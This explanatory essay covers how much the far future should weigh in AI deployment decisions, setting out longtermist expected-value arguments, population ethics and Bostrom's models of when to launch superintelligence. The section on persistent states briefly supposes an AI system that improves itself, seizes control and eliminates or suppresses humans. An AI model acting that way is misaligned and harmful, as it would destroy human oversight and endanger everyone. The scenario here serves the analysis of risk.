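# How much the far future should weigh in decisions about AI

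## What the question means: patience, moral weight and the picture of one decisive future

Longtermism is a family of views in moral philosophy which hold that improving the distant future, thousands or even millions of years ahead, is one of the main moral tasks of people living now. It grew out of older arguments about saving, population and human extinction. It matters for artificial intelligence because many writers on AI treat the arrival of very capable systems as a single event that will determine whether history continues and how well the rest of it goes. If they are right, nearly all the value at stake in a decision about AI lies in the far future, and the right decision may depend on how much that future should count.

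### One choice, judged in three ways

Suppose a government controls an AI system much more capable than any human expert and can deploy it now or in twenty years. Deploying it now carries a 5% risk that it kills everyone. In twenty years, after more safety research, the risk would be 1%. If deployment goes well, the system's medical discoveries will end most deaths from ageing and disease. These numbers are invented, but the philosopher Bostrom analyses the same kind of choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

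Someone who counts only people alive now will probably deploy today. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, which comes to about 1.2 billion over twenty years, most of them already alive today. By comparison, cutting the risk by four percentage points saves, on average, about 320 million of the world's eight billion people.

Bostrom measures outcomes in years of life. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it gives a higher life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. This threshold applies only to a choice between launching at once and never launching,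 judged by life expectancy alone. When Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, the best choice in many of his cases is to delay by months or a few years. He compares the situation to that of a patient deciding whether, and when, to have risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

Someone who counts everyone who will ever live will probably choose to wait. Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that most species in humanity's position could expect about 10,000 more centuries. If those centuries are on average as good as this one, reducing extinction risk by four percentage points is worth 400 centuries in expectation, while waiting delays the benefits by 20 years.

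Even this evaluator has a reason to hurry if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime and a successful deployment would remove that danger. Waiting raises the chance of a safe deployment from 95% to 99%, or by roughly 0.2% a year. If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is higher than that, deploying today is better for the long run too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could quite easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

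A third evaluator declines to add any of this up and instead asks who gave the government authority to expose eight billion people to a 5% chance of death, whether those people have agreed to it, and whether the government owes something particular to its own citizens or to patients who will die during the wait. In this view, deaths that the government would cause and deaths that it would fail to prevent do not belong in one sum, and both dates may be unacceptable without consent. Defenders of the far future's importance leave room for such questions. Ord says that his method yields only considerations of value, not ones about personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, likewise sets aside special obligations, justice and how much the present generation must sacrifice.

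### The two-branch model

The evaluator who counts everyone is relying on what can be called the single-trajectory picture. AI is one fork in the road, one branch leads to a good future and the other to a bad one, and the branch taken fixes the value of everything afterwards. With p as the probability of the good branch:

value = p × V(good) + (1 − p) × V(bad)

This is an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives and otherwise saves none has an expected value of five lives.

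Suppose an action raises p by a small amount d. The expected gain is d × [V(good) − V(bad)]. Take the value of the present century as 1, a good future as 10,000 and extinction as 0. Raising p by one ten-thousandth, or a hundredth of a percentage point, is then worth as much as everything good that happens this century. If a good future is worth a million, raising p by one millionth is worth as much. If the bad branch is a lasting tyranny or a world of suffering, V(bad) may be negative, which makes the gain larger still. Unless near-term costs and benefits are enormous or the change in p is minute, they can be ignored and the options ranked by p alone. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb to this effect, which Beckstead quotes. The rule, called Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the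 value the future could hold.

The model gets its force from the size of V(good). Ord draws the future as a curve, with time along the bottom and the value humanity realises at each moment as the height, so that the total value is the area underneath. The future's worth as a multiple of the present century's is then the product of two factors:

(average value per year ÷ present value per year) × (duration in years ÷ 100)

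Ord thinks each factor might be a billion or more. The construction works only if value is a quantity that we can add up and assign to dates, and on some theories of value, it isn't.

Beckstead adds the other half of the reasoning, which is that an x% risk of extinction reduces the expected value of the whole future by x%. But he thinks that value can also change without a fork. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values, for example, might make every later century slightly better. He calls such lasting shifts trajectory changes. The two-branch model leaves them out, which is one of several reasons to doubt that it fits AI.

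### Patience is not delay

In this debate, patience means counting a given amount of welfare equally whenever it occurs. Economists call this a pure time preference of zero. A patient person can still discount for other reasons. As Ord points out, a dollar may do less good later because its recipient will be richer, and a future benefit may be worth less because it may never arrive. Delay means postponing a step, such as deploying an AI system, to learn more or make it safer.

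For people who care only about those now alive, being more patient, in the sense of discounting the future less, can be a reason to launch superintelligence sooner. When Bostrom adds a pure discount rate of 3% a year to his basic model, the best launch date moves later, because centuries of extra life count for less while the risk of dying soon keeps nearly all its weight. The effect reverses if life after superintelligence would be far better than life today, because impatient people then want the improvement quickly. For someone who counts all future generations, patience usually favors launching later, since giving distant centuries full weight makes even a small cut in extinction risk worth a long wait.

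An illustration by the mathematician and philosopher Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, shows how much depends on patience. He describes a discount rate at which welfare now is worth twice the same welfare a century later and four times that of two centuries later. At that rate, a million years of constant value add up to only about 144 years' worth, so the two-branch model loses the vast V(good) that drives it.

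### Who counts, and for how much

Moral weight is how much the welfare of a being or population counts compared with that of others. A prior question is which beings are moral patients, meaning those whose interests count in their own right. Sidgwick (1907) sided with those who include every being capable of pleasure and pain. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, also include conscious software, which they think plausibly has a moral status at least comparable to that of humans. Someone could agree that such a mind counts and still give its welfare less weight than a person's.

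Someone can believe that a woman born in the year 2500 will matter exactly as much as anyone now alive, yet see no reason to make sure that she is born. Two views of population differ on whether there is such a reason. On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains in total, no matter whose welfare it is. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often those who already exist or will exist whatever we do.

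Suppose a world of one billion happy people gained a second billion, just as happy, and the first billion were no worse off. On the total view, this would double the good in the world. On most person-affecting views it would improve nothing, because nobody who would have existed anyway would be better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's version of this idea, that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". In the case of the government with its AI system, these person-affecting views count the loss of eight billion lives, while the total view also counts the loss of every life that might have followed.

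Person-affecting views face a problem because our choices affect which people come to exist. Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, and conception at a slightly different moment would almost certainly have produced somebody else. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it.

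Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to establish population ethics as a subject, imagined a community that can either conserve or deplete its natural resources. Depletion would make life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But the choice also affects who is born. The people who later live in the depleted world would not have existed under conservation, and their lives, though poor, are worth living, so depletion is not worse for any of them. If what is bad must be bad for someone, the community did nothing bad by choosing depletion, and hardly anyone can believe that. This is the non-identity problem. It arises for AI too, since an early deployment that left the world damaged but habitable would also change who was born into it.

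Many philosophers respond by giving up the person-affecting idea and moving to something like the total view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that view implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people who all live very well. Parfit looked for a theory, which he called Theory X, that avoids both this conclusion and the problem with the person-affecting idea, and philosophers are still looking for one.

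### A short history

None of these ideas is new. *Henry Sidgwick*, a page on the website Utilitarianism.net, quotes his principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's unless more good is likely to result in one case than in the other. The principle seems to apply regardless of when a person is born.

Ramsey applied the same impartiality to economics when he asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments because he thought discounting was "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. He admitted that his rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally propose. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Critics of longtermism still complain that impartiality over time requires too much sacrifice from people in the present.

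According to Beckstead, Parfit argued at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the worst thing about a nuclear war that killed everyone would be the loss of trillions or more possible later lives and of all that humanity might have achieved, rather than the deaths themselves.

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) applied the total view to the prospect of space settlement and concluded that utilitarians should above all maximise the chance that humanity settles space. Even very long delays to technology could be worth accepting if they made survival more likely. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom favours much shorter delays, largely because he counts only existing people and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

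Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis widened the claim from survival to the general course of development. He argued that what matters most "from a global perspective" is doing what is best, in expectation, for the path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. He did not claim to be very confident of this, but he thought it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence. Greaves and MacAskill made the claim more precise and defended it under a wider range of moral assumptions. They took "the far future" to begin about a century from now. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a 600-page academic collection, brings together supporters and critics and includes Ord's chapter on trajectories.

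### Three positions and five disputes

The three evaluators represent the three main positions. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Others give priority to people alive now and judge AI mainly by how it would help or harm them. A third group holds that duties, relationships and consent limit what anyone may do for the sake of the future, however large that future is.

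They disagree on five points, and each concerns some part of the two-branch model:

- Who counts. If possible people and digital minds add nothing to what is at stake, V(good) shrinks to what the future holds for those who exist already or will exist anyway.
- Discounting. If welfare counts for less because it comes later, most of a long future drops out of the sum.
- Tiny probabilities. Multiplying a minute change in p by a vast value gives a large number, and it is disputed whether such a number should decide what we do.
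- Predictability. The model is of use only to someone who can tell whether an action raises p or lowers it.
- The single turning point. There may be many forks or none, and what one generation settles about AI a later one may be able to undo.

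## Strong longtermism: the view that effects on the far future come first

Greaves and MacAskill give the standard argument for strong longtermism, with numerical estimates. Their main thesis is axiological, meaning that it is about which options are best. They also defend a deontic thesis, about what we ought to do, which needs further premises about duties and personal sacrifice.

### What the thesis claims

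The axiological thesis has two clauses. In the most important decisions that people face today:

1. Any option that comes close to the best overall also comes close to the best for the far future.
2. Any option that comes close to the best overall does far more good in the far future than in the near future.

"Good" here means good in prospect, given what the decision-maker can know, compared with wasting the money or time. Near-term benefits can still be large on this view; Greaves and MacAskill claim only that much larger ones are available. Their claim covers how a society or an individual spends money that could go to any purpose, and which career an individual chooses. In a 2019 version of the paper, they made a similar claim about "a wide class of decision situations".

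Both clauses follow from a condition that they call the benefit ratio. It holds when the greatest far-future benefit that we can get without net harm to the near future is many times the greatest near-future benefit that we can get. Suppose the most that anyone can do for the near future with a certain budget is worth 10 units, while some project is worth 100 units to the far future and does the near future no net harm. The best option overall must then be worth at least 100. If "close to the best" means within 10%, any option that qualifies is worth at least 90. At most 10 of those units can be near-future benefits, because nothing on offer provides more. At least 80 must therefore lie in the far future, or eight times as much. That is the second clause. In general, if the ratio is n and "close" means within a fraction e of the best:

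far-future benefit ≥ [(1 − e) × n − 1] × near-future benefit

Those 80 units are 80% of the 100 available for the far future, unless another option would do even more for the far future by harming the near future. To prove the first clause, Greaves and MacAskill therefore exclude options that do net near-term harm, a restriction they regard as innocuous.

For decisions about spending, it probably is. But it isn't for the government that can deploy its AI system now or in twenty years. Waiting would lose about 1.2 billion lives and save about 320 million on average, so it does net harm over the next century, and the proof doesn't support it. Anyone who defends waiting has to weigh the harm to the present directly against the gain to the future, as Bostrom did in 2003.

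### How many lives lie ahead

Whether the benefit ratio holds depends partly on how many people the future will contain. Greaves and MacAskill collect several benchmarks for how long humanity might last: at least 87,000 more years based on our record of surviving natural hazards, about a million based on how long similar species last, and about a billion if we last until Earth becomes uninhabitable. They then take six scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), each with a conservative estimate of the population it could support. The digital lives in these scenarios are conscious minds running on computers.

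| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (mammalian reference class) | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth (digital life) | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System (digital life) | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way (digital life) | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

These numbers are so far apart that the largest scenario with any real probability makes up almost all of the expected total. Someone who thinks there is a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way must add 0.0001 × 10³⁶ = 10³² lives to that total. If the same person is otherwise sure that humanity will stay on Earth and last as long as a typical mammal species, that adds only about 10¹⁴, a negligible amount. By comparison, a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total.

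Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. A one-in-a-trillion chance that biological humans settle the Milky Way is enough to reach that number. Newberry's estimate is about 10³⁰, or about 10²⁸ under extremely pessimistic assumptions about the larger scenarios.

Many people will distrust a total that depends on such speculative possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with them, so they repeat their calculations with two smaller numbers. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the Solar System, with no chance of digital minds or wider settlement. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, allows only for biological life on Earth. Thornley's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, reaches 10¹⁴ differently. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years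 that Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century, the expected number of lives is 0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴.

### Effects that do not fade

A huge future would make little difference to our decisions if the effects of our actions died away within a few generations. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, and they agree that it is true of some decisions. To find exceptions, they look for persistent states, which are conditions that tend to last an extremely long time once the world is in them. If the world may soon settle into one of two such states, and we can change the odds between them, the effect will last as long as the state does. This is the two-branch model with a reason to think that the branches stay different.

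Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Artificial superintelligence could also produce one, in two ways. An AI system might improve itself until it could take over the world, then eliminate or permanently suppress humans in pursuit of its own aims. Or an authoritarian country might build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. Its leader could prevent rebellion with an AI police force and eventually hand power to an AI successor that had the same goals, could copy itself and would never grow old.

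### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for doing good in the near future. Distributing them in malarial regions saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives. For the long-term projects, they calculate the expected benefit by multiplying the reduction in risk that $100 buys by the expected number of future lives.

Greaves and MacAskill start with asteroids. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on the Spaceguard Survey and had tracked more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. They estimate that each $100 spent reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If there are 10²⁴ future lives, each $100 saved at least 500 million of them in expectation.

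Further searching would do less good, because the survey has already found most of the large asteroids. The chance that one at least 10 km across hits Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that with warning we could cut this chance by a twentieth:

1/150,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 300 billion

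Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion, or 12 million lots of $100. Each $100 therefore reduces the risk by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

For pandemics, they put the risk of extinction over the next century at 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by a hundredth. This is an absolute reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each $100 spent.

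For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The spending would therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Since $1 billion is 10 million lots of $100, each $100 would reduce the probability by 10⁻¹² on average.

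Multiplying each reduction by the three population figures, and rounding as Greaves and MacAskill do, gives these results:

| Use of $100 | Risk reduction | Lives, main (10²⁴) | Lives, low (10¹⁸) | Lives, restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding remaining large asteroids | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
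| AI safety | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main and low estimates, every long-term project beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and digital minds never exist, the remaining asteroid work falls far short of bednets and pandemic prevention falls slightly short, but AI safety still beats them by a factor of 4,000. Under those assumptions, the case for putting the far future first therefore depends on AI.

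The AI figures have the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety work achieves. Experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, so 0.1% is meant to be cautious, but the figure for what $1 billion would achieve is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate. They also consider assumptions much less favorable to AI safety spending. If the risk were 0.001%, $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, and the future held 10¹⁴ lives, then $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They think it unreasonable to hold all three assumptions together, but admit that this is contentious.

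Some people think these estimates are far too cautious. A commenter on Thornley's account said they knew of nobody working to prevent catastrophe who thought $1 billion would reduce its probability by only 1 in 100,000. But people who choose to work on a problem probably tend to be optimistic about solving it.

The comparison also applies to individuals. A $10,000 donation to AI safety has about a hundred-thousandth of the effect of $1 billion, but it also buys proportionally fewer bednets. Greaves and MacAskill expect small donations to do slightly more good per dollar, since donors tend to fund the best opportunities first. They think a graduate choosing between AI safety research and development economics faces much the same comparison.

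Even if none of these projects worked, society could pay for research into better ones or invest the money until a good opportunity appeared. In 1790, Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, with most of the money to be paid out after a century and the rest after two. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. A critic who says we can do nothing useful for the far future must therefore also argue that nobody will find anything useful to do later.

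### Why safety outranks speed

Decisions about when to develop or deploy a technology raise a different problem, since delay has a cost of its own. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated that cost for the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, contains about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could run at once is then:

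10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Even if all future people are biological and each star supports ten billion of them, the loss is more than ten trillion possible lives a second. Newberry cautions that Bostrom's figures are for how many people could exist, not how many we should expect.

Bostrom ranked safety above speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. A delay loses only the years it lasts, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly everything that would have followed. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if a settled universe would be equally valuable in each of a billion years, then a 1% better chance of getting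 it is worth ten million of those years.

By the same calculation, a government that waits twenty years to deploy its AI system loses 20 years out of a billion, or two millionths of a percentage point of the future's value. It gains four percentage points, which is two million times as much. The deaths during the wait barely affect the result, though they would matter a great deal to someone who counts only people alive today.

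Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, remark that Bostrom gave only minimal argument for ranking the probability of settlement above its speed. Because the universe is expanding, the number of galaxies we could reach falls every year, so a late start permanently reduces what humanity can achieve. This adds to the loss from delay, but it would have to add a great deal to overturn a ratio of two million to one. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on an effective altruism community website, writers now typically use that phrase for the loss from failing to expand into space, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late.

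Bostrom's conclusion was different for people who hold a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, people would lose an average of about 40 years of life to extinction, a terrible loss but comparable to those from poverty and disease. If there is even a 1% chance that some of them will live that long, perhaps because medicine halts ageing, they may have an enormous amount to gain. They would then want technology to be safe, but also to arrive soon enough to save them. Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence analyzes this second case in detail.

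### Which assumptions the argument needs

Greaves and MacAskill first assume that value is total welfare and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value. They then consider how far they can relax these assumptions and still defend strong longtermism.

Preventing extinction matters much less on a person-affecting view. But in many AI scenarios the future is full of people, or of digital minds that may matter as much, and the question is how well their lives go. Greaves and MacAskill think that on nearly every plausible view, it would be better for those lives to go well. They exclude "narrow" person-affecting views, on which we cannot compare outcomes with different people in them. Someone who expects the future to be bad on balance also has reason to work on AI, because a long, terrible future would be worse than a long, tolerable one.

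However, this reply requires a lower probability than the 0.1% in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, which covers every AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, including extinction itself. Someone with a person-affecting view should count only the share of that 0.1% in which a large population lives on in bad conditions, and Greaves and MacAskill do not estimate that share. It could be fairly small without changing the result, since AI safety beats bednets by 4,000 to 1 even on the restricted estimate. But if most of the survivors were digital minds, the result would also depend on whether their welfare counts.

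Risk aversion seems to strengthen the argument, because these projects make the worst outcomes less likely, which is what a risk-averse person wants most. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about giving priority to the worse off.

They concede, however, that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat the argument. They also say the argument may depend on how it treats very small probabilities, and they list this among its weakest points, along with the cost figures and the worry that we are clueless about the far future.

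### How far the argument reaches

Greaves later returned to the subject with Christian Tarsney. Greaves and Tarsney think that the standard argument, even if it succeeds, supports only what they call minimal longtermism. On this view, philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should put significantly more resources into reducing existential risks from technologies such as AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Expansive longtermism goes further in three respects:

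| | Minimal | Expansive |
|---|---|---|
| What improves the far future | Possibly only direct work on technological risks | A wide variety of projects |
| Decisions in which the far future matters most | Unrestricted budgets, careers and a few areas of regulation | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Spending at which this stops being true | Possibly less than 2% of world GDP | Not even at more than 50% of world GDP |

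Minimal longtermism is still demanding when applied to AI. It implies that far-future effects should largely determine how much society spends on AI safety research, whether a talented graduate goes into the field, and how governments regulate the most capable systems. The government deciding when to deploy faces this kind of decision. But a hospital choosing software to read its scans could probably ignore the far future. Greaves and Tarsney give the similar example of a transport minister, who can ignore it when planning a city's buses because the minister has no power to give the transport budget to AI safety.

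On the expansive view, the hospital's choice matters for the far future too. Greaves and Tarsney describe an argument that almost everything we do slightly affects economic growth, education, social norms or the balance of power between states, and that each of these affects the long run. If the future is big enough, even a choice of breakfast might matter more for its effect on growth than for its taste. They find this suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows how much more good a dollar does when spent on reducing existential risk than on bednets, or how much of that advantage remains when a choice affects the far future only indirectly. The argument does not require us to know whether a particular effect is good or bad, and Greaves and Tarsney think this is unclear for growth. Faster growth might shorten a period in which existential risk is temporarily high. But if the values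 of powerful governments and companies improve over time, faster growth might bring advanced AI before those values have improved enough.

They also consider projects that do not aim mainly at reducing technological risk, and think the most promising are investing money for future philanthropists and promoting space settlement. They are less convinced by attempts to speed up growth on Earth, which may only bring forward a level of welfare we would reach anyway, or by attempts to improve humanity's values permanently, which people have been trying to do for thousands of years.

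How much society should spend on reducing existential risk depends heavily on how good the opportunities are. In an illustrative model, Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world spends 0.001% of its GDP on existential risk, about $1 billion a year, and that returns are logarithmic, so doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar. If the next dollar at current spending does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which leaves about $3,570 a year for each person to live on. They report that some longtermists believe the ratio is ten or less and others believe it is 10,000 or more.

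The AI figures in the 2021 paper imply very high spending in this model. With bednets as the benchmark instead of cash for the poor, the restricted estimate gives a ratio of 4,000, which makes half of world GDP the best level of spending. The low estimate gives a ratio of 40 million, which would leave each person about $1.25 a year to live on. Everyone would starve, so the model clearly breaks down long before that point. At best, logarithmic returns are plausible for a middle range of spending.

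Greaves and Tarsney doubt that a society devoted to preventing catastrophe would need to be so grim. People would rebel against living on rice and beans so that everyone else could work on reducing risk. Once the cheapest safety projects have funding, the best remaining ways to reduce risk may be things people want anyway, such as competent government, good education and a healthy economy.

The case has therefore narrowed since 2019, when Greaves and MacAskill applied it to a wide class of decisions. In *Essays on Longtermism*, the 2025 collection for which Greaves and Tarsney wrote their paper, Greaves and colleagues describe longtermism more weakly still, as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Someone could accept this while denying that improving the long-term future comes first.

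The figures for AI safety may also need revising as spending changes. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation that focused on AI safety, Open Philanthropy, which spent less than $30 million a year on it. They said this neglect was crucial to their argument, and they were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world GDP already went to the best long-term projects. On the restricted estimate, if returns are logarithmic, a hundredfold increase in spending would reduce AI safety's advantage over bednets from a factor of 4,000 to a factor of 40.

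## The view that people alive now come first

Those who put people alive now first hold that moral claims belong to actual people, because someone who never comes to exist can't object to anything. A woman dying of motor neurone disease, by contrast, can object to a policy that delays a cure by twenty years. On this view, anyone who would let millions of actual people die so that more people can live in the distant future has to explain who has a claim to that sacrifice.

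Governments already mostly put people alive now first. When a health ministry decides whether to approve a drug, it weighs the drug's benefits to patients against its harms, and ignores how many people might live in a million years. Governments do make some plans for later generations, such as for nuclear waste, but they spend far more on their present citizens. Supporters of this view can argue that AI should meet the same test as any other technology, and that longtermists are asking for an exception.

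Bostrom's 2026 paper applies the view to AI in detail. He argues that doing without superintelligence isn't safe, since most people now alive would die within decades anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it.

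### Now or never

If the choice is between launching at once and never launching, Bostrom puts the highest risk worth taking at 97%. He assumes that a successful launch would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. The 1,400 figure is roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007, because healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year.

A more general version of the rule allows life after the launch to be better as well as longer. Launching at once beats never launching if:

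x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The yearly risk of death is m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, so remaining life expectancy is 1/m₀ in the first case and 1/m₁ in the second. The weights q₀ and q₁ represent how good a year of life is before and after the launch.

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and equal quality of life, the limit is 97%. If life afterwards is twice as good, it rises to 98.6%. But if superintelligence cures some diseases without stopping ageing, and so adds only 20 years, m₁ is 1/60 and the limit falls to 33%, or 67% if life is also twice as good. Someone who cares only about people alive now but doubts that AI will end ageing therefore has much less reason to gamble.

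### How long to wait

Most people think there are options besides launching AI now and never launching it. Bostrom's next model allows for a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year while people keep dying at the current rate.

Take a system that would carry a 10% risk today. Launching it now gives people an average of 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 more years of life. If they wait a year, about 2.5% of them will die first, and each of those deaths loses 1,260 expected years. That is an average loss of about 31 years per person. People get back one of those years by living through the wait, and the other 30 must come from a safer launch. For this to happen, the risk has to fall to about 7.8%:

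0.99 + 0.975 × (1 − 0.078) × 1,400 ≈ 1,260

A year's wait therefore pays only if safety researchers remove more than a fifth of the risk in that year.

If waiting is worthwhile at all, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to this level:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) If the risk is already at or below this level, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

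| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waits tend to be short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, so waits are also short unless the risk is very high. If the risk is extreme and nothing reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

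By this standard, the government that can reduce its risk from 5% to 1% by waiting twenty years should launch today, because launching now gives people an average of 1,330 more years of life, while waiting gives them about 856.

However, a short wait would do less harm than the model implies. If everyone had a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million would. Most people's deaths are decades away, but the model spreads the danger evenly over time. At the actual death rate, waiting a year to launch the system with a 10% risk would be worthwhile if the risk fell to about 9.4%, a much easier target than the model's 7.8%. The gap between the model and actual deaths narrows over several decades as today's population ages, so long waits remain very harmful.

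### Discounting, better lives and aversion to gambles

Bostrom then considers people who care less about a year of life the later it comes. At a pure discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch then less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, instead of multiplying it by 35, so the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%.

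When people have less to gain from a launch, they also have less reason to hurry, as long as life is equally good before and after it. For a system with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best waiting time rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

But if life after the launch is twice as good, impatient people want the improvement soon, so the same discount rate shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7. In this example, discounting favors an earlier launch once life afterwards is about 23% better.

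Further improvements in quality shorten the best wait by less and less. With the 3% discount rate, the best wait is 4.1 years if life afterwards is ten times as good, and it never falls below 3.6 years however good that life is. When life afterwards would be enormously better, the chance of reaching it matters most, and a short wait improves that chance.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom therefore makes each added year count for less than the one before, with the rate of decline taken from health economics. At his middle setting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This moves the best launch dates somewhat later, and fewer cases favor an immediate launch.

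### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research will probably speed up once researchers have a superintelligent system, then slow down. Before anyone can build one, they have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months after that point, fast progress for about another year, progress at roughly the original pace for several more years, and very slow progress from then on.

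Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the system is ready. A decision-maker who also controls the speed of development may do best to hurry until then and pause afterward, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Hurrying helps because a month of research on the finished system improves its safety more than a month of research beforehand.

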